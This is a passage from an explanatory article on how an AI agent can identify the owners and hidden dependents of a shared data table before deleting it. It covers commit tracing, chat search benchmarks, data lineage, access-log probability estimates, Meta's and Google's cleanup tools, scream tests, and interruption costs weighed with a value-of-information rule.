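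Reading the commits can change whom the agent should ask. Suppose A made 40 commits to build the tables while on the growth-data team, and now works on another team. B's six commits were part of moving every pipeline in the company to a new scheduling program, and this folder was one of dozens. B contributed more recently but has probably never looked at the data. The agent should ask A what events_daily_v1 was for, even though A came last in the ranking.

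### Tracing an agent's commits to a person

The top-ranked account belongs to an AI agent, which can't be an owner in the sense used here because it can't take responsibility for a table or answer for its deletion. One person may have asked for the change in its commits, and another may have approved it. The agent looking for the owner can't assign the score of 10.7 to anyone until it has found them.

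Inferring who owns a piece of code is becoming an everyday problem for AI agents. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes a version of its model Claude that works inside Slack, a workplace chat service. Anyone in a channel can give it a task, and it can write code, search messages and follow up on unfinished threads. In an interview, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu of Anthropic says that a team can tell Claude Tag to watch a channel for bug reports, propose a fix for each one, and tag the engineer who last changed that part of the code.

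That is a sensible shortcut for a bug fix. The engineer probably remembers the code, and if the tag reaches the wrong person, the fix waits a little longer for review. The shortcut is much weaker for a deletion, for the reasons that made the old recommender at Meta unpopular. The agent's own commits can also hide the human owner. Wu says that Anthropic's internal version of Claude Tag now lands 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests. In a repository like that, Claude will quite often be the last to have changed a piece of code, and the instruction only works if the agent keeps looking until it finds a human.

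When an AI agent made an earlier change, how far the agent looking for an owner has to search depends on how the earlier one was working. According to Anthropic's documentation, when Claude works in a Slack channel, its commits and pull requests list the Claude GitHub App as author and link to the thread they came from, but when someone requests the work in a direct message, the pull request lists that person as author. Claude Code and Cursor, which run on an engineer's own machine, add a line to the commit naming the tool as co-author, according to *AI Coding Impact*, a help page from the software analytics company Typo. A search by author alone would miss that line and credit the engineer with close knowledge of code that the tool may have written.

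For the twelve commits in the example, the agent would:

1. Open the pull request that contained them, and note who approved it and who merged it.
2. Follow the link to the Slack thread and see who asked for the work.
3. If no one asked for it that day, look for a standing instruction and find out who set it up. Anthropic's *Fix bugs* describes prompts that keep Claude watching for new reports as they arrive.
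4. If the thread is missing or out of reach, ask an administrator. Claude Tag keeps a log, open to administrators, of what it has done and who requested each task.

Tracing an action by Claude back to the person who started it can be awkward. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns that connected systems record the action under Claude's service account, not the employee's name, so identifying the employee means matching two separate logs. A thread may also have several people in it. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* gives the example of three engineers and a product manager debugging together, and says that in a channel Claude isn't acting on behalf of any single user.

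The people named in these records differ in what they can tell an agent. Someone who requested a change wanted a result, such as an end to an error message, and may never have seen the code. A reviewer who approved the change has at least accepted it on somebody's behalf, but there may be no human reviewer. Wu and her colleague Thariq Shihipar say that a named code owner approves every change by hand in the most critical parts of their products, while an automated reviewer increasingly does the whole review in the "outer layers". If an agent wrote a change and another program reviewed it, the requester may be the only person in the record.

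Agents can also inflate the commit count. An agent may commit its work every few minutes, so twelve commits can come from one afternoon's task. Counting pull requests would be fairer. In the example, all twelve commits belong to one pull request, which updated a software library in every pipeline the company runs. A platform engineer asked for the change and B approved it. The highest score in the table therefore falls to one, for a routine change approved by B, who still knows nothing about growth-data's tables.

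### Searching chat for the owner

Teams often hand over ownership in conversation. When a company breaks up a team, someone may well write "we'll take the dashboards" in a channel and never update the ownership tag. Chat can therefore contain evidence that no catalogue or repository has, if an agent can find it among all the other messages.

*How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) gives a favourable example. Before a new feature launched, Steph Soderborg, in product operations at Anthropic, asked Claude Tag to find every colleague who had requested it for a customer. Claude Tag ran about 20 variants of the search across Slack and after 26 minutes returned a list covering about 24 customer accounts, with each requester's name, team and a link to the original message. It was blocked from a product-feedback hub where some requests collected, so it gathered what it could from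 mentions of the hub elsewhere in Slack.

The links are worth copying because they let a reader check each name. A second job shows why checking matters. Soderborg asked for every product problem that large customers had reported in the past week, and Claude posted 37 issues, 23 open and 14 resolved. When she asked it to check its work, it added 15 more. If those were all genuine, the first pass had missed more than a quarter of the issues. These are a vendor's accounts of its own product, and Todorova doesn't say how many names or issues were still missing.

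Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SlackBench*, offer a proper test. They built a Slack workspace with 15 channels and about 3,000 messages, in which people and coding agents carried out research projects together. About 70% of the messages were either written by humans or heavily rewritten by them. The conversations refer to real code in 14 GitHub repositories and to nine shared documents. The benchmark has 140 tasks of four types:

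- 58 ask for a specific piece of information, which may be spread over several channels and repositories;
- 48 have no answer within the limits set, or rest on a false premise, and the agent has to say so and explain why;
- 14 ask for a summary, such as one person's contributions for a letter of recommendation;
- 20 ask the agent to recognise someone from how they behave over a long period, such as a team member who takes credit for another's work.

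The researchers tested 33 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. Three other researchers, who hadn't helped build the benchmark, did the same tasks and were allowed to use AI tools. The table shows some of the results, in per cent.

| Model and harness | Search | No answer or false premise | Summary | Behaviour | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
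| Human researchers | 91 | 90 | 82 | 75 | 84.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Antigravity | 70.7 | 90.3 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 80.3 |
| Muse Wonder, Muse Code | 81.0 | 62.5 | 71.4 | 80.0 | 73.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 67.8 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 83.3 | 73.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 62.1 | 54.2 | 65.7 | 60.0 | 60.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 38.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 | 15.0 | 27.5 |

Only five combinations scored above 66% overall, and the best falls within the margin of error for the human score (77% to 92%). The gap is clearer in plain searching, where people scored 91% and the best agent 81%. Several agents did better than people at recognising behaviour, but there were only 20 such tasks, so each is worth five points. The main runs used a medium setting for reasoning length. The models that Li and colleagues also ran at a high setting generally improved. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, went from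 56% to 68%.

None of the tasks involves identifying a resource's owner, and a real company has far more than 3,000 messages. The researchers' analysis of the agents' errors is the most applicable part, since most of those errors would also lead an agent to name the wrong owner.

When asked who the main contributor to a project was, some agents chose the person who had written the most messages, but that person might only have been running experiments on a system someone else had designed. Similarly, when an agent searches for a table's owner, the name that appears most often could belong to an analyst who keeps complaining about the table.

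Other agents found a plausible answer in one channel and looked for confirmation only there. An agent asked for the last meeting between two collaborators could find one, check the messages around it, and miss a later meeting mentioned in another channel. Similarly, an agent that finds a message saying "we own this" in a team's own channel could miss a reorganisation announced elsewhere.

The agent also tended to keep conclusions it had drawn from early evidence. In one task, it had to determine whether a researcher had used the older or newer version of some test software. It found an early message saying that the newer version lacked a feature the experiment needed, and concluded that he had used the older one. It then opened the channel's later history, where the team reported adding the feature to the current project and running the experiments there, but it did not change its answer.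 People who inherit a table also tend to appear late in the conversation, so an agent that has identified a likely owner should look specifically for messages suggesting that someone else owns the table.

Agents sometimes treated a plan as if someone had carried it out. For example, an agent asked what a section of a paper contained might invent the contents from nearby files, when the team had only proposed writing that section. Similarly, "Let's move the growth tables to marketing analytics" is only a plan until someone in marketing analytics agrees.

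Even strong models had trouble with false premises. One question asked which condition Jordan had recommended dropping from an experiment. The agent named the condition correctly but didn't notice that Nancy had made the recommendation. In 25% of the tasks of this type, GPT-6 Astra gave a specific answer first and mentioned only at the end that the answer rested on a different premise. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 8%. "Who in growth-data owns events_daily_v1?" has a false premise because the growth-data team no longer exists. It would be safer to ask what happened to its tables.

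Exact wording is another obstacle, because people in a chat seldom use a resource's full name. In one failed task, an agent found a message about "the EM paper" and spent dozens of steps trying to work out what EM stood for. It opened the channel that contained the paper's full title but still gave the title of a different paper. Other agents concluded that something hadn't happened because no message contained their search terms. A search for events_daily_v1 should therefore include other names the team might have used, such as "the old events table", "the daily events job" or the name of a dashboard that it feeds.

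How agents access the messages also affects their scores. When the researchers gave them the whole workspace as files instead of Slack search tools, scores rose by an average of 7.85 points. Agents spent most of their calls reading when they had the files, but about half of them searching when they had the search tools. Few companies will give an agent a copy of every message, and they probably shouldn't, but an agent with ordinary access can still read the whole thread around a search result before drawing a conclusion. It should also keep track of which channels it can't see. Finding no message about a handover is weak evidence that none happened, since it could have taken place in a private channel.

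Searching chat for the full name events_daily_v1 finds nothing, but searching for "growth tables" finds a thread from the week the company dissolved the team. In it, a manager suggests that marketing analytics take over the tables. Two people react with a thumbs-up, but neither works in marketing analytics. The candidates are now A, who built the table and has moved on, B, who has only edited the code in passing, and marketing analytics, which may or may not have accepted the table. The agent has good reason to ask A and marketing analytics, but no grounds yet for calling either the owner.

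## Finding the people who rely on the resource without owning it

Even if marketing analytics confirms that it took over events_daily_v1, it may not know who uses the table, because a team that inherits a table seldom gets a list of its readers. Some readers may not know that they depend on it either. Google describes the same problem with obsolete systems in a book chapter on retiring them. For example, a team may read a report that somebody else built from a second table, without knowing that the second table draws on events_daily_v1.

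### Hyrum's law

Hyrum Wright, a Google engineer, observed that once an interface has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever the documentation promises. Programmers now call this *Hyrum's law*. A giant warning in the documentation doesn't help, according to *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law*.

The standard example is the order in which a hash table, a common structure for looking items up quickly, returns its contents. Its designers never promised to keep that order, but programmers come to rely on it, often without noticing. *Fighting Hyrum's Law in LLVM* (2026) describes the same mistake inside compilers, the programs that turn source code into code a machine can run. When the order shifts, the compiler's output varies from one build to the next.

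A data warehouse table has many properties that nobody promised. For example, its rows may always arrive before 6 a.m., or its customer column may never have been blank. An agent could break a report that runs at 6:15 just by rescheduling the job that fills the table, so it may need to find whatever depends on the table even before making changes much milder than deletion.

Hyrum's law is a rule of thumb about systems with many users, so a table with six readers may have no surprising uses. But Google points out that removing a system removes all its behaviour at once, which exposes dependents that smaller changes had not affected.

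### Searching code, dependency graphs and data lineage

The simplest search is for the resource's name in all the code the agent can read. It can find a job that hasn't run for months, because the job's code is there whether or not it has run lately. It fails when a program puts the name together as it runs:

```
table = f"events_{period}_v{version}"
```

A search for `events_daily_v1` would miss this line, but a search for `events_` would find it, along with many irrelevant lines that an agent can read quickly. Code search also misses queries that people keep outside the repositories, in spreadsheets, dashboard tools or notebooks on their own laptops.

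A dependency graph is more exact for code. Build systems record which libraries each program needs, and package managers do the same for software that teams share. An agent can follow these links back from a library to everything that uses it, directly or indirectly. Google says this kind of analysis is often enough to find all the dependencies within code. It works less well for connections that form only when a program runs. Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) gives the example of a list that matches web addresses to pieces of code. The graph can't show whether anyone ever visits an address, so Meta adds that information from its logs. The graph can also miss a program that looks up a table by name when it runs.

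For tables, the equivalent is *data lineage*, a record of which tables feed which other tables, reports and dashboards. Suppose a nightly job copies part of a table into a summary, and forty people use a dashboard that draws on the summary. The table's log shows only the copying job. The lineage connects that job to the dashboard, whose viewing history may identify the forty people. An agent should therefore follow the lineage through every downstream table to the reports and dashboards that people use.

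Lineage records stop where data leaves the systems that the lineage tool covers, for instance when someone downloads a file each month and opens it in a spreadsheet. The agent also needs to know how the tool builds its record. If it uses past queries, a job that last ran before the query log begins will be missing from both the log and the lineage record, so when the log shows no users, an empty lineage record is not further evidence that there are none.

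### What access logs show

An access log records actual reads, including reads from spreadsheets and notebooks that a code search can't find. Some reads aren't evidence that anyone needs the data. Backup software and data quality tools may read every table, and the agent's own queries will be in the log if it has previewed the table. The agent has to set these entries aside, but it should keep any entry it can't explain.

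Reads can also be missing from the log. A program may use a cached copy, or export the underlying files by a route the log doesn't cover. The most serious gap is usually the reads made before logging began.

The log for the events_daily_v1 table covers 14 days and shows no reads. A job that reads the table every 90 days has about a 16% chance (14/90) of running in a randomly chosen 14-day window, so it would not appear in the log about 84% of the time.

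Suppose the agent thought there was a 10% chance of such a job before it opened the log. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance afterwards. Let *p* be the chance beforehand, *w* the length of the log and *T* the time between runs, with *w* no longer than *T*. If nothing else reads the table:

`chance after an empty log = p × (1 − w/T) / (1 − p × w/T)`

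The numerator is the chance that the job exists but doesn't appear in the log, and the denominator is the chance of an empty log whether or not the job exists. The result is 0.0844 / 0.9844, or about 8.6%. The agent has learned very little from two weeks without a read.

The table below repeats the calculation for other jobs and for a 120-day log. Each row starts from a 10% chance that a job of that kind exists.

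| Job runs every | Chance it appears in a 14-day log | Chance it exists if that log is empty | Chance it appears in a 120-day log | Chance it exists if that log is empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 30 days | 47% | 5.6% | 100% | 0% |
| 90 days | 16% | 8.6% | 100% | 0% |
| 365 days | 4% | 9.7% | 33% | 6.9% |

If the log is complete, 14 days of it rule out a daily job. A 120-day log also rules out the quarterly job, even if it runs about a month late, but a yearly job could still exist. The 10% is a guess, but the log would change other starting estimates only slightly too. For example, an agent that started at 50% would end at about 46%.

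The calculation also assumes that the log could start on any day of the quarter, but finance reports tend to run just after a quarter ends. If a report runs in the first week of April, a 14-day log read on April 14 would show it. A log read in mid-May would miss it, so finding that log empty would leave the 10% unchanged. The agent should check whether the log includes a month-end or quarter-end before drawing any conclusion. It can also ask the platform team for older logs. If there are none, the team could start keeping them for the next clean-up.

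### From a program in the log to a person

Log entries often give an account name that doesn't identify anyone. In the online shop, the log for the shipping-rates file might show an account called `svc-labels` reading it every few minutes. To find somebody who can answer a question about it, the agent could:

1. Look up the account in the access system, which may record who requested it and which program uses it.
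2. Find that program in the service catalogue and check who owns it.
3. Find out where the program's output goes, for example from a report's mailing list or, here, from the location of the label printers.
4. Ask the program's owner what the change would break, and ask someone who uses the output how much that matters.

The last step may involve two people. The engineer who maintains the label software can say whether it will still work if a field is renamed, and the warehouse's shift manager knows how long parcels can wait if it doesn't.

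When several programs share one account, the text of the query, the machine it came from and the time it ran can help the agent tell them apart. A query that arrives at exactly 6:00 on the first working day of each month almost certainly comes from a scheduler. Even an entry under an employee's own name may come from a job she set up years ago and has forgotten, so the agent should ask her about it and also find out who receives the results.

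### Asking in a user channel

Some uses leave no trace that an agent can read, so the agent may have to ask in a channel where the data's users talk. Someone there may remember that the auditors ask for these figures every spring. But the people most likely to be surprised by a change may not be in the channel, or may know the data only as a number in a report, so a few replies of "not us" rule out only the people who sent them.

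People also claim to need things they don't. Microsoft's *Managing resource efficiency in Azure and on-premises datacenters* (2015) reports that owners who were asked about a server typically said they needed it, and that some were hoarding. If the agent asks people what they use the resource for and when they last used it, it can check their answers.

### How SCARF and Sensenmann decide that something is unused

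Meta and Google have automated much of this search. Meta's *Automating data removal* (2023) describes its Systematic Code and Asset Removal Framework (SCARF). For each type of data, such as a table, SCARF looks for code that refers to the data and counts reads in production, excluding backup traffic. As a fallback, it searches the company's code for the name as plain text, which catches references that the dependency graph misses. Any sign of use blocks automatic deletion, so even a debugging script that nobody runs any more will prevent a table from being deleted until someone, or SCARF itself, removes the script.

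If SCARF finds no use of the data, it files a ticket to notify the responsible team that it will remove it. After a waiting period it blocks all reads and writes, so any program still using the data gets an error. It deletes the data only after a further period. Engineers can object, but SCARF doesn't wait for them to acknowledge the ticket, so it notifies the data's owner without consulting them. For code, it usually does consult engineers, by sending them the proposed deletion to review. In some programming languages, Meta trusts the analysis enough to skip the review.

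Engineers can also overrule SCARF when it finds signs of use. If a product that Meta is shutting down still receives one request a day, Meta's *Automating product deprecation* (2023) treats the timing of its removal as a business decision. For internal tools, SCARF can help engineers identify each remaining user and ask whether they mind losing the tool.

Meta reports that SCARF removed 12.8 million types of data from 21 storage systems in a year. Its blog posts also say that SCARF deleted more than 100 million lines of code over five years, in more than 370,000 change requests. The abstract of *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023) gives 104 million lines "in the last year alone". These figures are hard to reconcile, and the abstract probably mixed up the two periods. Engineers at Meta also delete code themselves, and *Code Improvement Practices at Meta* (Mockus, Rigby and colleagues, 2025)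 describes a profile badge for those who have deleted 100,000 lines.

Google's Sensenmann, which deals only with code, combines the build system's dependency graph with a log of every run of the company's internal programs (Norman, 2023). It marks the programs in use, and every library they need, as live and proposes deleting the rest. In Norman's example, the unused program last ran over a year ago.

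Tests complicate this, because Google's test system keeps running a library's tests even when no real program uses the library. If those runs counted as use, Sensenmann would never remove the library. It therefore tries to match each test to the library it checks, so that it can remove both together. Some programs exist only as examples, and others run where Google can't log them, so engineers can add such programs to a blocklist to keep Sensenmann from removing them.

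Sensenmann sends its proposed deletions to people for code review. Norman reports that it submits over 1,000 deletions a week and has removed nearly 5% of Google's C++ code. He says engineers' feedback on the proposals is more often negative than positive.

Neither company gives an error rate. Meta says engineers often find that SCARF has treated dead data as live and rarely find the reverse, but concedes that wrong deletions of code can reach production. Deleted code is easier to restore than deleted data because the old version stays in the repository. For data, Meta relies on the blocking period and, in many systems, on backups.

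These safeguards allow SCARF to delete data without hearing from the owner. An agent with one code search and a 14-day log has much weaker evidence, so it shouldn't copy SCARF's use of tickets without the safeguards.

### The scream test

The blocking period in SCARF is an automated form of the *scream test*, in which someone disables a resource in a way that is quick to undo and waits to see who complains. Microsoft used the test on its own servers before moving them to the cloud. It had no good inventory and didn't always know who owned a server, so engineers "essentially just turned them off", one recalls in Microsoft's *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management*. About 15% of the machines turned out to be unused. According to *Microsoft uses a scream test to silence its unused servers* (2022), the company's IT department looked for a recorded owner first, and concentrated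 on servers using no more than 2% of their processing power around the clock.

By 2015, Microsoft was running the test in four stages of about a week each. In the first week, anyone who logged on to the server saw a message asking them to contact the IT department. In the second, the server restarted every four hours, and in the third, all its services stopped. In the fourth, the team asked for permission to decommission it. Staff could reverse any stage quickly by moving the server to a different group in the company's directory.

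Microsoft says it put 15,000 servers through this process in seven months and got a response for 98% of them within 30 days, which leaves about 300 with no response in that time. The 98% figure measures how well the test found owners, not how many dependents discovered a problem months later.

Before shutting down an old system at Google, the responsible team often announces a series of planned outages, each longer than the last. Teams that didn't know they used the system find out while the outages are still temporary, so they can prepare or ask for more time.

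To run a scream test on a table, an agent could withdraw read access or rename the table, leaving the data in place. Either is usually easy to undo, but work that depends on the table may stop until someone does. Because the test changes a shared resource, the agent needs approval from someone with authority over the table. It also has to make sure that complaints can reach it. An analyst who sees only "table not found" may spend the morning looking for a mistake in her own query. Microsoft's logon message avoided this by telling people whom to contact.

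A scream test can miss rare jobs, just as a log can. Microsoft's third stage lasted a week, and a week's outage has only about an 8% chance of catching a job that runs every 90 days. A 14-day log followed immediately by a 14-day outage covers 28 days and raises the chance to 31%. v-wiki, an IT practitioner's blog, advises waiting for a full business cycle, which for a financial system means at least until month-end, but a quarterly report needs a longer wait.

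Silent errors are harder to deal with, because waiting longer may not reveal them. A program that can't find a table may treat it as empty and report no sales, or carry on with last month's figures. Nobody sees an error, so nobody complains. Blocking access to a table is therefore a better test than emptying it, because a query on an empty table still succeeds. v-wiki also suggests switching off the alerts that the outage would trigger. That avoids false alarms, but an alert may be the only sign that a program has failed, so it is safer to redirect the alerts to whoever is running the test.

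The scream test is unsuitable for safety functions. A standby database may do nothing for years, until the main one fails. If someone turns it off, no one complains, and the company loses its protection without knowing. Microsoft exempted disaster-recovery servers and inactive members of server clusters from its usage thresholds. An agent has to recognise such resources from their settings, their documentation, or someone who knows the system, because they are normally idle even when they are needed.

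### Looking for readers of events_daily_v1

The agent's code search finds the job that fills events_daily_v1 but nothing that reads it. The query behind the finance report is in a reporting tool that the agent can't search. Lineage shows no downstream tables or dashboards, but the warehouse builds its lineage from the same 14-day log. The list of people with read access doesn't help because it includes every analyst in the company.

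It is the middle of the quarter, and the simple calculation still gives about an 8.6% chance that there is a quarterly reader. The chance is closer to the original 10% if such a reader would run only after the quarter ends. A scream test would have to continue past the end of the quarter to catch one, and the first complaint might come from someone in finance with a report due that day.

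## Deciding whether a question is worth the interruption

The agent has run out of places to search for readers of events_daily_v1, but there may still be one it missed. A colleague might be able to answer in a sentence, but they are busy with something else, so the agent has to decide whether the answer is worth interrupting them.

### What interruptions cost

The best-known measurements come from Gloria Mark's group at the University of California, Irvine. For *No Task Left Behind?* (2005), Mark, Gonzalez and Harris observed 24 managers, analysts and software developers at a company that ran computer systems and accounts for investment firms. A researcher followed each person for about three days and timed their activities to the second. The observations totaled more than 700 hours.

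People spent about 11 minutes on a project before switching to another or being interrupted. Interruptions, some of them self-inflicted, cut short 57% of these stretches. People resumed 77% of the interrupted work the same day, after an average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds, and worked on more than two other projects in the meantime.

The 25-minute average includes time people spent on other work before they returned, so not all of it was lost. The standard deviation was almost 55 minutes, so a few very long gaps probably pulled the average up. But the average leaves out the time people needed to remember where they had been. One worker said he sometimes repeated a test because he had forgotten running it. When a Gallup interviewer suggested that interruptions must reduce productivity, Mark agreed but said nobody knew by how much.

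The field study also separated people's own work from help they gave with work they weren't accountable for. An agent that asks another team about its table is requesting such help. People resumed their own interrupted work the same day 82% of the time, but they resumed interrupted help to others the same day only 44% of the time. Someone interrupted while answering an agent may well not finish the answer that day.

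*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) reports a laboratory experiment with 48 people, most of them German students. Each played a personnel manager back from holiday and answered three sets of 12 emails. They answered one set undisturbed, but during the other two a "supervisor" phoned or messaged about every two minutes, either with personnel questions or with unrelated ones, such as how many hot dogs to buy for 240 employees.

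| Condition | Minutes on emails | Words per email | Stress (1–20) | Frustration (1–20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 22.8 | 31.5 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Questions on the same subject | 20.3 | 29.2 | 9.5 | 6.6 |
| Unrelated questions | 20.6 | 30.2 | 9.1 | 6.5 |

Interrupted people finished their emails about 10% faster, without making more mistakes. They also wrote a little less, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers suggest that people speed up to make up for the time they expect to lose. The times in the table leave out the minutes spent on the supervisor's questions, so they don't show that interruptions save time. Each set took only about 20 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether people could keep up that pace all day. It does suggest that a flood of questions from agents could put more strain on a company's staff without reducing output at first.

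Workers in the field study said that interruptions about their current project helped them. The experiment found no benefit when an interruption was about the same subject as the task, but the supervisor's personnel questions gave participants nothing they could use in their emails, so a question that bears directly on someone's work could still be welcome.

DX's *What Makes Some Interruptions More Disruptive Than Others?* summarises a later University of Calgary study of developers that used task-switching records and a survey. The time of day and the source of an interruption predicted disruption better than the developer's experience or the task's priority did. Interruptions disrupted programming and testing most. Developers stayed away from a task longer when they interrupted themselves than when others interrupted them, but they found interruptions by others worse, perhaps because they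 couldn't see them coming. DX also cites earlier research in which returning to a task took 15 to 30 minutes, which fits the Irvine figures.

### Where 23 minutes and 15 seconds comes from

Popular articles often say it takes 23 minutes and 15 seconds to recover from an interruption, or round the figure down. UC Irvine's notice of a *Forbes* article, for example, says it takes over 23 minutes "to fully regain focus". Neither of Mark's two papers described above contains the figure. The field study's average is the 25 minutes and 26 seconds given earlier, presumably the source of the "25 minutes" in a magazine article quoted by Poynter, a journalism institute. The laboratory study didn't measure how long people took to return to a task.

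The figure does appear in a doctoral dissertation by Mark's co-author, *The Nature of Managing Multiple Activities in the Workplace* (Gonzalez y Gonzalez, 2006), which reports that 36 people at two companies took an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds to resume interrupted work. Mark gave the same number in her Gallup interview and in the slides for a talk, *The Challenges of Multitasking* (Mark, 2008).

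The number is genuine, but the popular description is wrong. The researchers measured how long people took to return to a task, not how long they took to regain their focus, and counted only work resumed the same day.

The calculations below use the published paper's figure of 25 minutes and 26 seconds, or 0.42 hours, as the time lost by asking one person one question. This is probably too high for a short question. In part of their analysis, Mark's group set aside interruptions of two minutes or less as not significant, reasoning that people should be able to recover from them. But a high figure is a reasonable starting point because the agent then has to justify each question.

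### The value-of-information rule

The *value of information* is how much the expected outcome improves if somebody answers a question before the decision. An answer that couldn't change the decision has no value. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this old idea from decision theory into a rule for language-model agents.

Let θ be the thing the agent is unsure of, such as which flight a customer would like best. The agent gives each possibility a probability, b(θ), and each action *a* has a payoff, U(θ, a), that depends on which possibility is true. The expected payoff of acting at once is that of the best action on present beliefs:

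`V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a)`

A question *q* has several possible answers *y*. Each has a probability p(y) and would change the agent's beliefs to b_y. The value of the question is the average payoff after hearing the answer, minus the payoff of acting at once:

`VoI(q) = Σ p(y) × V(b_y) − V(b)`

If *c* is the cost of asking, the agent should ask when `VoI(q) − c` is above zero.

Dong and colleagues have the language model supply the probabilities itself:

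1. The model proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
2. It estimates the probability of each possibility.
3. For each question, it predicts how likely each answer is and re-estimates the probabilities as if it had received that answer.
4. The agent works out the value of each question and subtracts the cost.
5. If the best question is still above zero, the agent asks it and starts again. Otherwise it acts.

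The researchers tested the rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both 2025 models that newer ones have long since overtaken, on four tasks:

- guessing which of 100 animals someone has in mind, for a payoff of 1;
- choosing the right diagnosis from 15, using real conversations between doctors and patients, for a payoff of 10;
- predicting which of three flights a customer will prefer, given five earlier choices;
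- buying a product in a simulated online shop after the researchers had removed details from the request.

They compared the rule with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when it had enough information, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. They report that the rule matched or beat the best of these in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned only the alternatives.

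The rule's advantage is that it accounts for the stakes. In one example, an agent with a 90% confidence threshold stopped after nine medical questions and gave the wrong diagnosis, while the agent using the rule kept going until the thirteenth and changed its diagnosis. In the animal game, where less was at stake, the agent using the rule stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca, with a stated confidence of only 55%. The threshold agent continued to question 17 and gave the same answer.

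The results were less good when questions were expensive. The table shows Gemini's scores on the two guessing tasks combined.

| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative | What the alternative did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Asked five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Asked until 50% confident |
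| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Asked nothing |

When the penalty for asking was highest, the agent would have done better never to ask. This may be because an agent that always picks the question with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated. The models' probabilities were also less accurate for diagnoses than for animals. An agent that applied the same rule to busy colleagues might well bother them too often.

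### When the person asked isn't the user

In all four tasks, the person who answers the questions is the one the agent is working for. A customer who spends a minute answering questions about flights gets a better flight, but the engineer who built events_daily_v1 and then moved to another team gets nothing from a lower storage bill. Gonzalez y Gonzalez found that 22.8% of interruptions at the two companies in the dissertation concerned work the interrupted person wasn't responsible for, and thought that only the person interrupting benefited from those.

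An agent deciding whether to ask before deleting a shared resource needs to consider more than its requester's interests. If it ignored the losses of those who depend on the resource, deletion would always look best, so no answer could change its decision and it would never ask. If it counted those losses but ignored the time of the people it consulted, it would ask everyone who might know something.

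Adding up the hours of everyone affected avoids both mistakes. It can still be unfair to the one engineer who remembers the old tables and gets every question about them, unless the agent spreads its questions among colleagues.

### The table in staff-hours

Suppose deleting events_daily_v1 saves storage worth one staff-hour. If the table has a dependent, the company loses 40 staff-hours rebuilding the data and repairing whatever relied on it. The chance of a dependent is 9%, rounded up from the estimate based on the 14-day log. Asking takes 0.42 staff-hours, and we assume for now that the answer is always correct.

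- Deleting without asking is worth `1 − 0.09 × 40 = −2.6`.
- Leaving the table alone is worth 0.
- Asking, and deleting only if there is no dependent, is worth `0.91 × 1 − 0.42 = 0.49`.

The agent should ask. In 91% of cases, the answer will be that nobody needs the table, and the question will look like a waste of time in hindsight. But the other 9% are bad enough to justify asking every time.

Now suppose the agent can make a reversible change instead, such as moving the table to an archive from which staff can restore it. If someone who depends on the table loses access, the company then loses 2 staff-hours rather than 40.

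- Archiving without asking is worth `1 − 0.09 × 2 = 0.82`.
- Asking first is still worth 0.49.

Even a perfect answer would now add only 0.09 (0.91 minus 0.82), and asking for it would subtract 0.42, so it is better for the agent to archive the table and notify people. Asking would be better even here if the question took less than about five minutes of somebody's time.

The 0.82 figure holds only if the company can still restore the table when someone who depends on it notices it is gone. If the warehouse keeps deleted tables for only seven days, a quarterly report will probably fail long after that, and the loss is 40 after all. Archiving also costs money, and if it saves less than about two-thirds of what deletion would, asking about deletion is the better choice.

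The notice also has to cause little interruption. If it interrupts somebody as much as a question would, archiving is worth only 0.40. A line in a change log that people read when it suits them is far less disruptive, but the people who need to see it may miss it.

This calculation also leaves out authority. Archiving another team's table may be worthwhile for the company but still not be the agent's decision to make. A standing rule would settle that in advance, for example by allowing the platform team to archive any table that has no reads.

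### If the estimates are wrong

All of these numbers are uncertain, so the agent should check how much each would have to change to alter the decision. The table below shows the effect of changing one estimate at a time in the case without a reversible option.

| Estimate | Value used | Asking is the best choice if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a dependent | 9% | between 1.1% and 58% |
| Loss if there is one | 40 hours | above 5.7 hours |
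| Gain from deletion | 1 hour | between 0.46 and 35 hours |
| Cost of asking | 0.42 hours | below 0.91 hours |

The chance of a dependent and the size of the loss are the hardest to guess, but they affect the decision least. Either could be as low as a seventh of the agent's estimate and the agent would still be right to ask. The decision is much more sensitive to the time that asking takes. Asking two people takes 0.84 hours and leaves a net benefit of 0.07 hours. Asking three takes 1.26 hours, which is more than the deletion can save, so the agent would do better to leave the table alone.

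A wrong answer does more damage than a wrong estimate. Suppose that when a dependent exists, the person asked fails to mention it with probability *m*, and the agent then deletes the table. Each such mistake turns a result of 0 into a loss of 39, so asking is worth:

`0.91 − 0.42 − 0.09 × 39 × m = 0.49 − 3.51m`

This falls below zero once *m* passes 14%, so asking is worthwhile only if the person would know about a dependent at least six times out of seven. Marketing analytics could easily fall short of that, since it may have inherited the table without a list of its readers. If it had only an even chance of knowing about the finance report, asking and then trusting a yes would be worth −1.27. Once *m* is above 26%, the agent shouldn't delete the table based on a yes alone, even if it has already asked.

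An agent that needs someone's approval anyway can ask to archive the table instead of deleting it. If archiving saves as much as deletion and the loss is 2, asking is still worth about 0.45 even when the person would miss half of all dependents.

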